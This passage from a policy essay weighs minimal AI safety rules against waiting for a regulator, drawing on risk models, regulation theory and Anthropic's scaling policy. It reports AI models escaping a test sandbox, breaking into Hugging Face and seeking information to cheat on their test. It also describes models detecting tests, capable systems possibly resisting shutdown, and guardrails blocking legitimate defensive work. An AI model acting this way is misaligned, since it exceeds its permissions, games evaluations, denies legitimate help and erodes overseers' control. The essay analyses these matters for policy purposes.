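A delayed benefit may come too late for some people. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a safety rule had delayed such a cure by three years, correcting the rule later could not have made up for the deaths.

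Option value therefore favours restraint when the harm would be irreversible, and speed when delay would permanently forfeit benefits. Often both are true, and the size of each loss then matters. The argument supports minimum safety requirements more strongly than a ban, because a few cheap requirements involve little unrecoverable spending, delay few benefits, and can be repealed by parliament.

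### An invented calculation

Suppose that a country needs 36 months to build a competent regulator, and that until then a new technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each month. These figures are invented. The chance of avoiding a disaster is 0.99 in any one month, and 0.99 to the power of 36, or about 70 per cent, over the whole period. That leaves about a 30 per cent chance of a disaster before the regulator is ready.

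A well-aimed floor cuts the monthly chance of a disaster to 0.4 per cent, which lowers the chance over 36 months by 17 percentage points, to about 13 per cent. The floor is therefore worth having if it costs less than about 17 per cent of the loss a disaster would cause. If that loss would be $100 billion, the floor is worth up to $17 billion. A badly aimed floor, such as one with strict rules about gas on a machine whose real danger is dust, cuts the monthly chance only to 0.9 per cent. Firms may spend just as much complying with it, but it is worth at most $2.6 billion.

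| Monthly chance without a floor | Monthly chance with the floor | Chance over 36 months without it | Chance over 36 months with it | Most the floor can cost, as a share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.4% | 30% | 13% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 30% | 28% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The general condition is that a floor pays if

C < L × [(1 − f)ᵀ − (1 − h)ᵀ]

where C is everything the floor costs, including delayed benefits, L is the loss from a disaster, h is the monthly chance of disaster without the floor, f is the monthly chance with it, and T is the number of months until the regulator is ready. The formula treats the monthly chance as constant and counts only the first disaster. It also assumes that the floor doesn't change how long the regulator takes.

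That last assumption, which is part of the fourth premise, may be false. Suppose the regulator would remove the danger completely once it opened. The good floor could then delay its opening from month 36 to about month 90 before a disaster became more likely than with no floor, while the badly aimed floor could delay it by only four months. Opening the regulator sooner would also greatly reduce the risk, even without a floor. If the country opened it in 18 months with no floor, the chance of disaster would be about 17 per cent, not much higher than if it opened in 36 months with a good floor.

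The economist Li Gan published a much fuller model of this kind for AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The catastrophe he considers is an irreversible loss of human control, and he takes his figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which writes proposals for pacing AI development. At full speed, going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leading company could instead put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then develop its models at the original pace while the spare computing power still goes to safety. Even if safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than his central figure, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.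 Gan stresses that the magnitudes are judgements rather than estimates.

His least comfortable result is that slowing down can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend more months alongside dangerous models with no better protection. In one of his cases, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A safety floor that merely delays a technology can do the same, so a floor is worth having only if it makes each month safer or provides time that somebody puts to use.

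Small monthly risks also add up faster than people expect. Gan calculates that capping the risk at about 5 per cent a month for 30 months would by itself allow a total risk of up to 77 per cent.

### The evidence on AI

Nobody knows the monthly chance of an AI disaster, so the premise has to rest on rougher evidence about speed and incidents.

Technology can change much faster than regulators write rules. Gan cites research finding that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The federal cyber-reporting duty that Khan describes still bound nobody after four years, long enough for training computation to grow about 256-fold at that rate. Capability need not grow as fast as computation, and some agencies write rules faster than that, so the comparison shows only that by the time a regulator opens, the technology may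 be quite different from the one its founders had in mind.

Amodei thinks the gap has widened. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of an AI company, and such people have often overestimated their own products. But even if the danger took three times as long to arrive, it would come in 18 to 36 months, which is less time than the cyber-reporting rule has taken.

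Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that standard-setting and transparency may be too slow to protect the public from an unexpected danger, so federal experts should have the legal power to respond at once. Emergency powers only help if officials can recognise an emergency, so this approach also requires part of the institution to exist early.

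#### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known incident so far happened in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. The following week OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with some of their safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. According to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), the models reached the internet without human direction and tried to get secret information that would help them cheat on the test. One of them was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and another, more capable model was still in internal testing.

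Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. The political response was quick for a legislature. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill that same week to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI published its own account of the failures in late August (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states were making inquiries.

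People disagree about what the incident proves. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told WVPE that it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model carrying out cyber operations. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, replied in the same report that "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Nguyen and colleagues agree with Cools, and warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself.

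Both sides could be right, since the models may have chosen the target while the company chose the conditions. That would be somewhat encouraging for the floor, because lawmakers can regulate how a company runs a dangerous test without understanding why its models behave as they do. The incident also bears on the second premise, because the harm reached another company while at least one of the models was still unreleased. A regulator that waited for widespread deployment would have acted too late in this case, however good its staff was.

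#### What has not happened

No AI incident has yet caused mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, concludes this from the incident reports that leading AI companies have disclosed. Companies may not disclose everything, but a disaster of that size would be hard to hide.

The clean record is evidence against the premise, though weaker than it looks. If powerful models had been in wide use for 36 months, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month, there would still be a 70 per cent chance of a clean record. A clean record of that length makes a monthly chance above about 8 per cent hard to believe, but it is only weak evidence against lower ones. Most of the record also comes from models weaker than today's. The premise is therefore plausible for AI but unproven, and since nobody has measured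 the monthly chance of disaster, nobody has good grounds for certainty either way.

This leaves legislators in what *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly, the report says, that "responding prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies", while delay "could leave society vulnerable to serious risks". This is Collingridge's dilemma, but with less time to decide. The report proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, as SB 53 does by making companies disclose how they manage risk. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, such rules raise the value of waiting, because legislators learn more in the meantime.

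*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that acting too late is often a worse mistake than acting too early. When a failure can spread rapidly between connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burdens of acting early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying test, usually only add up. This is a good reason to be more cautious about an AI system that runs a power grid than about one that writes advertisements. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the harm from early restrictions can also multiply if they keep out a small firm whose product others would have built on.

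### The case for learning from mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that governments try to prevent far too much. *Searching for Safety* argues that taking risks makes life safer, because people try things, some of them go wrong, and everyone learns what to avoid. Wildavsky called the ability to recover from an error and come back stronger "resilience", and thought it usually works better than "anticipation", or trying to prevent errors.

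Wildavsky argued that safety rules can make people less safe. Banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record may push people towards a substitute that nobody has studied. A rule that requires today's safest practice prevents anyone from finding a safer one, as Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* explains. A rule that makes a country poorer also leads to deaths, because people survive misfortune better when they can afford doctors, healthier food and safer neighbourhoods. CEI, an advocacy group sympathetic to Wildavsky, takes him to mean in *Risks in the Modern World* that a regulation must at least save more people than it kills.

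Much of this is right, which is why C belongs in the formula. But trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can trace its cause. Wildavsky recognised the first limit and accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". The other two limits are reasons to introduce some rules early. Without a register and a duty to report leaks, the owners of 64,000 ammonia machines may each have a small accident and learn nothing from one another.

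His point that rules can freeze today's best practice is harder to answer, but it applies mostly to rules that prescribe a design. If the act only limits how much a machine may leak, an engineer can still invent and use a better valve, which she couldn't do if the act specified the valve.

In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires governments to act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this blocks every course of action, including inaction, because there are risks on all sides. People may die of gas if parliament allows the ammonia machine and may go hungry if it doesn't, so the principle rules out both choices. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

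A floor doesn't have to rest on that principle. The condition C < L × [(1 − f)ᵀ − (1 − h)ᵀ] counts people who go hungry as well as people who are gassed, and many proposed floors would fail it. Sunstein also allows an exception, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence that it threatens human existence. Sunstein adds that governments should choose the cheapest methods that reduce the risk, and a short list of requirements fits that advice better than a general licensing system does.

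His objection applies again, however, when both sides can point to a catastrophe. Supporters of fast AI development say that delay could hand the technology to an authoritarian rival or postpone the cure for the next pandemic. No principle about catastrophes can settle that argument by itself, so somebody has to estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much a given rule would change the odds. A modest rule that delays nothing is easier to defend than a long pause.

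*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, updates the case for resilience. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades. A model may improve in months, but hospitals, courts and factories adopt it slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. This gives institutions more time than the speed of AI development suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can keep powerful models from people who would misuse them for long, and they fear that trying would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared. They want governments to strengthen the likely targets of attacks instead, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, so that society can cope with a misused model wherever it came from.

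The Hugging Face intrusion offers them some support. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, before it knew who was behind it. It then turned to a Chinese model to help defend itself because, as Straight Arrow reports, safety guardrails meant to stop attackers also prevented it from using commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to analyse the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour some early rules, including transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and a legislature could make any of these part of a safety floor. They disagree with the floor's supporters about restraints on the models themselves. Their argument on this point depends on adoption being slow enough for defences to keep up, but the July incident began with a test inside one company and did not involve adoption. Hugging Face could improve its own defences, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran the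 test.

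## What can a minimal safety floor contain?

A legislature could have set conditions for the test OpenAI was running in July, but its members would have had to know which conditions to set, and somebody would have had to check that OpenAI met them. The third premise is that lawmakers and existing bodies can do both without a mature oversight institution. This is far easier for some rules than for others. A fire officer with a tape measure can enforce a minimum distance between a machine and houses, but enforcing a limit on how much gas the machine may leak requires instruments and someone trained to use them.

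### Kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by whether the government intervenes in a firm's planning, its actions, or their results. The government can tell the firm how to plan (a required management process), what equipment or methods to use (a prescribed design), or what results to achieve (a required performance). It can also forbid an activity, make firms register and report, or make them pay for harm afterwards.

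| Kind of rule | Example for the ammonia machine | What lawmakers must already know | Who can check it before a regulator exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | No machine within 300 metres of a home | Which activity is dangerous | Police, fire brigades and neighbours |
| Prescribed design | Every tank has an automatic shut-off valve | Which design works in every machine | Fire brigades with a checklist |
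| Required performance | No machine leaks more than a set amount of gas | How much is safe, and how to measure it | Independent laboratories, if a good test exists |
| Required management process | The maker studies how the machine could fail, writes a plan and follows it | What a good plan covers | Courts, which can see whether a plan exists but not easily whether it is any good |
| Registration and reporting | Owners register each site and report leaks within three days | Which facts will matter later | Courts and attorneys general, from records and witnesses |
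| Liability | The maker pays for injuries from gas | What counts as harm | Courts, after the harm |

A prohibition works well when the danger comes from something visible, such as a machine beside a bedroom, but fails when lawmakers ban the wrong thing. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, consider a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may make this discrimination harder for developers to notice.

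A prescribed design suits an industry whose firms all work in much the same way and whose technology changes slowly. In other industries it soon goes out of date, and a firm can comply with it without improving safety. In 2018 a self-driving car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. As Coglianese and Crum recount, the software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but failed to identify her, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. A rule requiring a supervisor in every such car would not have prevented the death, because this car already had one.

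Performance rules leave the design to the firm, which usually makes them cheaper to obey, but they work only as well as the test used to check compliance. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American emissions limit in the laboratory because their computers apparently recognised the testing equipment. On the road they emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the limit had led people to assume, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* reports that the company evaded the standard for seven years. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

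A test can mislead people even when nobody cheats. American carmakers designed their first air bags to protect a dummy the size of an average man, and the bags killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents.

AI models may detect tests and behave differently during them, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if their makers are honest. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet one of its safety criteria, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Performance rules still make sense for narrow uses of AI. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which can be tested in the same way as any other brake.

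Management rules are meant for cases where the government can neither measure results cheaply nor find one design that suits everybody. American meat inspectors, for instance, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to identify the points where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Processors choose their own limits and do not need advance approval.

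Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach for AI because AI is too varied for a single design or test. They compare the approach to a leash, which lets a dog explore but works only while somebody holds the other end.

The obvious risk is that firms will write safety plans they don't intend to follow. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show that punishing this can backfire. Suppose a safety study costs a firm $1 million, and the firm expects the study to recommend changes costing another $2 million. Without regulation, the firm skips the study. If the law fines firms $3 million for ignoring their own plans but nothing for having no plan, the firm still skips the study, because it can't be fined for ignoring a plan it doesn't have. It will do the study and make the changes only if the fine for having no plan is above $3 million.

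Sometimes requiring companies to plan is enough to change what they do. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of the facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. AI developers may have less reason to follow their plans, because delaying a model usually doesn't save money the way using fewer chemicals often does. Coglianese and Lazer's examples also come from industries that already had established regulators (meat inspectors were already in the plants), so they are weak evidence that management rules work before a regulator exists.

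Registration and reporting rules require less knowledge, because Parliament can ask where the machines are and which have leaked without knowing why they leak. These rules fail when reports come late, are too vague to use, or go unread.

Liability requires the least advance knowledge, since a court can wait to see what went wrong. It can still prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for damage will take more care. It works badly when victims can't trace the cause. It also works badly when the damage would be more than the firm could pay, because a firm with $2 billion has no more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one.

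Lawmakers can add penalties that do not depend on the size of the damage. Under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2* puts the maximum penalty at 30 per cent of the model's development costs. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $300 million.

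### A four-part test

These failures suggest four conditions for any rule that has to work before a specialist regulator exists.

1. Lawmakers can state it now. Two honest readers with the same facts would usually agree on whether a firm had complied.
2. Existing bodies can check it. Courts, police and attorneys general are good with dates, documents, sworn testimony and physical demonstrations. They can hire experts, but this helps only if the experts agree on a method.
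3. A sanction backs it. If a firm gains $50 million by hiding an accident and prosecutors discover one hidden accident in four, the fine has to be more than $200 million to deter it.
4. Lawmakers can revise it cheaply. It should not force firms into large investments that they cannot recover, and it helps if the crudest parts expire unless the legislature renews them.

Besides meeting these four conditions, a rule must lower the chance of a disaster, or produce information that helps somebody else lower it, by enough to justify the burden it imposes. A law requiring AI companies to paint their servers green would be clear, easy to check and easy to repeal, and violations would be easy to punish, but it would do nothing to prevent a disaster.

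### Four candidate rules for AI

| Rule | State it now? | Check it with existing bodies? | Back it with a sanction? | Revise it cheaply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report serious incidents promptly | Yes, with a short list of incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure the model's weights | Yes, as a list of controls | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the list expires |
| Demonstrate that you can shut the model down | Yes, for models the company hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
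| Do not release a model at unacceptable risk | No | No | Only unfairly | Not easily |

The wording of an incident reporting rule matters. In an incident involving OpenAI, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI became aware of the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September.

A duty to report within three days of discovery would have shortened the second delay but not the first, which lasted at least a month and perhaps three. A deadline that runs from discovery can even give a company a reason not to look. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep records of what their models do and review them regularly, and by starting the deadline when a careful company would have known, which is the sort of test courts routinely apply.

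The rule should also require the company to tell the victim, because an American law that only required reports to an office in Washington might have left the Australians waiting just as long.

The American cyber-reporting law that Khan describes has stalled, and a reporting rule for AI could stall too. But a legislature can write a short list of reportable incidents itself: a death or serious injury, the theft of a model's weights, and a model's unauthorized entry into someone else's computer system. The list would miss some incidents, but lawmakers could add to it later.

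**Security of model weights.** Companies could not meet a rule that required them to keep model weights safe from every attacker. RAND, a research organisation, says that its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" (quoted in Anthropic, 2026). Requiring specific controls would be more practical. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to have several people authorise access to its weights, to grant that access only temporarily, and to require a hardware device for logging in (Anthropic, 2026). A court could determine from access logs and an ordinary security audit whether a company does these things.

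But a company could meet every requirement on the list and still be easy to steal from. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that by late November 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said AI tools were uncovering problems on a similar scale across the industry. The list would therefore prevent careless losses and stop some thieves, but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service.

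The law might require a company to show every three months that it can shut down, within an hour, every copy of a model it runs. A court or a state official could appoint an engineer to observe the test. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that companies can already meet this requirement for models on their own servers.

The drill does not help with copies that a company has published or lost. It also proves little about a model that tries to avoid being stopped, because the model in the drill may have had no reason to resist. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* treats the ability to be stopped as a property of the model itself, and calls a system "corrigible" if people can shut it down or redirect it at any time. The article expects more capable systems to become able and willing to prevent this. Nobody yet has a test for corrigibility that a judge could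 rely on.

A ban on releasing models that pose an unacceptable risk seems like the most important of the four rules. To apply it, someone has to estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster with its safeguards in place, and compare that estimate with a limit. A legislature could set the limit, which is a political choice, but experts disagree about the measurements the estimate needs.

*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* describes how carmakers rate each electronic part by how much damage an accident would do, how likely a failure of the part is to lead to one, and how easily the driver could avoid it. Brakes therefore need stricter safeguards than a warning light. This method is harder to apply to large language models because nobody has a complete list of what they can do, so nobody can say how bad a failure might be. They also have few separate parts for an engineer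 to rate, and people supervise them less and less closely, which leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

The article discusses GPT-4, a model from 2023, but Anthropic's more recent experience is similar. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said ruling this out needed assessments "more subjective than we would like".

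If the law allowed each model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing mass deaths, a clean safety record could not realistically show that a model complied. Ruling out a yearly chance above p with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/p years without such an event, because (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of a clean record over n years, has to fall to 0.05. With p at 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 years of use for one model, or one year of use for each of 30,000 equally dangerous models.

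So a judge would have to choose between the company's expert and the government's, who could look at the same tests and reach opposite conclusions. Punishing a company on that basis would be arbitrary, and Locke's objection to rule without settled standards would apply.

A legislature could instead require each developer to write down its own estimate of the risk before release, with its reasons, and punish executives who lie. Courts can handle cases about lying, but a developer could honestly report a terrible risk and still release the model. Amodei's proposals for legislation, as Mathur reports them, would let regulators block releases, and even training or internal use, where they judge the risk unacceptable. Regulators could develop the expertise to make that judgement, but this power can't be part of a floor that has to work before the regulator exists.

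### Floors that people have proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made one of the first detailed proposals. Its initial standards would have required developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, decide how to deploy it based on those risks, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Courts could have checked whether a company had done an assessment or let outside experts in. They would have struggled to judge whether the deployment decision was based on the risks, because a company can nearly always say that it took them into account. The proposal also called for bodies to develop and enforce the standards, so it did not rely on courts alone.

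The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) is much stricter. It assigns each model a level, triggered by either the computing power behind it or what it can do. Developers would have to register their training plans and would be liable for harm their models contribute to, even after someone steals the weights. The most capable systems would need kill switches that nobody can remove. Registration, liability and the computing-power trigger all do fairly well on the four-part test. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but a court can check how much a company used by reading its bills.

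Other parts of the policy need an institution. Developers would have to satisfy government-appointed experts that a model was safe, and to give probabilities for various harms, as makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors do. The institute wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet these standards until they were in force. This part of the policy therefore puts institutions first and bans sales in the meantime. At the highest level, developers would need approval from the UN Security Council until an international AI agency existed, and any of the council's five permanent members could veto it.

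Under the biosafety default in *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, the strictest standards apply when the danger is unknown, so lawmakers would not have to measure it first. In biology, scientists can meet such standards because high-security laboratories for unknown viruses already exist. If the strictest security for AI is currently impossible, as RAND says of its top standard, the same default would in effect ban every model that experts do not fully understand, which at present means all the advanced ones. A milder version could work if it required unassessed models to get the strictest treatment that at least one developer has already managed.

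*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out six "minimum conditions" for a federal law. Developers must not set the standards alone. The standards must be mandatory, and the government must have final authority over them. Models must pass an evaluation before release. The law must provide a fair procedure for restricting dangerous models and independent checks that developers comply. It should override state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

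Most of these conditions require an institution. ARI accepts that a private market for independent checking does not yet exist and will take time to develop, so it wants the government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private checkers. The obvious candidate in the United States is CAISI, which is far from ready. If ARI is right that anything less fails the public, the third premise is doubtful, because a legislature cannot provide the minimum without an agency that can test models.

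ARI has a good reason for asking so much. It complains that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, and the rules that pass the four-part test don't either. Under those rules, the public would learn about accidents, weights would be harder to steal, and models that companies host would keep a working off switch. But a company could still release a dangerous model if it had assessed, reported and guarded it correctly. The third premise is therefore true, but only for a more limited safety floor than many of its supporters want.

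### Can a promise serve as a floor?

A voluntary commitment is not binding, but it might serve as a safety floor for a few years if companies reliably kept it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to examine because it was the first policy of its kind and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones.

In its original form, published in September 2023, the policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. If it could not apply them in time, it would pause development and deployment. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped the pledge to pause. It gave three main reasons:

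- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. The science of testing often could not show whether a model had crossed one, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

These rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic writes that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Hobbes makes a similar point about disarming alone.

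Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead over its competitors, and this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has that lead. The second is when all its serious competitors can already make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case for its own.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company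 would not keep. ARI is more critical and says all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

Anthropic's reasons may be sincere, though they were also convenient for a company in a race. Whichever mattered more, the old pledge would have failed the four-part test. The thresholds were unclear, the company judged for itself whether it had crossed them, the main sanction was embarrassment, and the pledge was too easy to revise. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic changed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said the relevant threats did not call for such protection, which may well be true, but it did not need anyone outside to agree.

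Williams and Freund describe a further problem with Anthropic's old policy, which would also arise under a statute that copied it. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The firm Coglianese and Lazer describe skips its safety study for the same reason. A law with thresholds therefore needs either someone other than the developer to decide when a model has crossed them, or a trigger that requires little judgment, such as computing power.

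Voluntary restraint has still achieved something. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it went beyond what it had promised, postponing the early training of its next model by six weeks and pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But Anthropic is free to resume when it chooses, and since 19 November it has had stock-market investors to satisfy as well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

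AI companies' promises may be most useful to lawmakers as evidence of what companies can do. Anthropic says that it put its third level of safeguards into practice at a reasonable cost. It has also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Nobody knows whether 14 days is long enough, but a court could check whether a company had waited that long. If a legislature required every developer to do what one of them already does, no company could say that the rule was impossible to follow, and the careful developer would no longer fall behind its competitors by following it.

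## Do early rules lead to good institutions? The debate on state-building

The fourth premise is that a limited safety floor won't stop a competent regulator from maturing afterwards. If it did, even a limited floor could do more harm than good. This premise is a prediction about politics, and scholars of democratisation, the change from authoritarian rule to elected government, have argued longest about predictions of this kind. They ask whether a country that gets some of what it needs early will get the rest later.

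A safety floor is like the public order that Huntington and Etzioni wanted first, because it protects people from harm. But it is also like an early election, because a government can arrange it quickly while the slower institutions around it are still weak. So someone could quote the same scholar for or against the floor. The scholars' explanations of why slow institutions do or don't follow are more useful here than the sequence they recommend.

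### The case for building the state first

Many authoritarian governments fell in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Western hopes for elections were high. *How Democracies Emerge* (Carothers, 2007) describes the reaction a few years later. The journalist Fareed Zakaria warned that newly elected leaders from Peru to Kazakhstan were restricting rights and abusing their power. The legal scholar Amy Chua argued that introducing elections and free markets together leads to ethnic conflict where one minority dominates the markets. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that democratising states get into more conflicts than stable autocracies.

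These worries led some scholars to recommend what Carothers calls sequencing. They argue that a country should first build a well-functioning state and the rule of law, with independent courts and officials who obey them, and only then turn to democracy. By that time, they expect, people will have the habits of restraint that keep mass politics under control. According to the University of Pennsylvania's Omnia, Mansfield and Snyder's own list of what a country needs includes a strong judicial system, a professional news media and organised political parties.

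### Elections and war

In *Electing to Fight*, Mansfield and Snyder offer the most systematic evidence for caution. They argue that states early in a transition to democracy are more likely than others to go to war, especially if their political institutions are weak.

They blame people who did well under the old regime, such as generals and large landowners. These people now need votes but don't want to answer to voters, so they look for a cause that will attract support without giving much power away, often nationalism. Opponents can show that the foreign threat is exaggerated if parties and newspapers are strong. When these institutions are weak, rivals find it easier to claim that the threat is even worse and that the government is too timid to meet it.

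Germany before 1914 is one of their examples. Aristocratic landowners backed the fleet that industrialists wanted, and the industrialists backed high tariffs on farm goods in return. Both groups relied on nationalist feeling. The government claimed that enemies surrounded Germany, and middle-class groups such as the Navy League responded that, if so, somebody tougher should be in charge. The government provoked crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 to prove that it was tough enough, but this only drew its enemies closer together.

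Mansfield and Snyder report the statistical test in an earlier article, *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*. They examine whether each state in the international system entered a war abroad in each year of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They rate each government from −10 to 10 by subtracting its autocratic features from its democratic ones. A score above 6 makes it a coherent democracy, a score below −6 a coherent autocracy, and anything between a mixed regime. Moving from −8 to 2 is therefore an incomplete transition, and moving from −8 to 8 is a complete one. They gauge the strength of a country's institutions by how concentrated authority is within the country, on a separate scale from 0 to 10.

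They found that the danger of war was greatest when an autocracy became a mixed regime while its institutions were weak. Countries that moved quickly to full democracy faced much less danger. The democratising states also tended to start the wars, so the explanation can't simply be that their neighbours attacked while they were in disarray.

Chile in 1879 fits the pattern closely. Five years earlier it had given the vote to all men who owned property, and it scored 3 for concentrated authority when the average was 5.6. During a severe economic slump, opposition politicians called the president's foreign policy cowardly, and mining companies planted pro-war stories in the press. The president had hoped to avoid war with Bolivia and Peru but declared it anyway.

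In *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers*, Narang and Nelson re-examined the data and found very few cases of an incomplete democratiser with weak institutions fighting a war. The statistical link between incomplete democratisation and war depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. This is a serious problem for the claimed link, because several countries fighting over one collapsing empire are closer to one event than to several.

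Narang and Nelson add that Mansfield and Snyder's case studies rarely involve the combination their theory is about. Of the two cases in the earlier article, Chile does, but Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus followed a transition classed as complete in the data. Mansfield and Snyder openly use Turkey to illustrate a different, smaller risk, so it can't support their claim about incomplete transitions.

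If this criticism is right, the numbers give little reason to delay elections for fear of war. The account of how threatened elites behave may still be right about Germany and Chile, and it is also relevant when a new safety agency threatens a manufacturer.

### Carothers's reply

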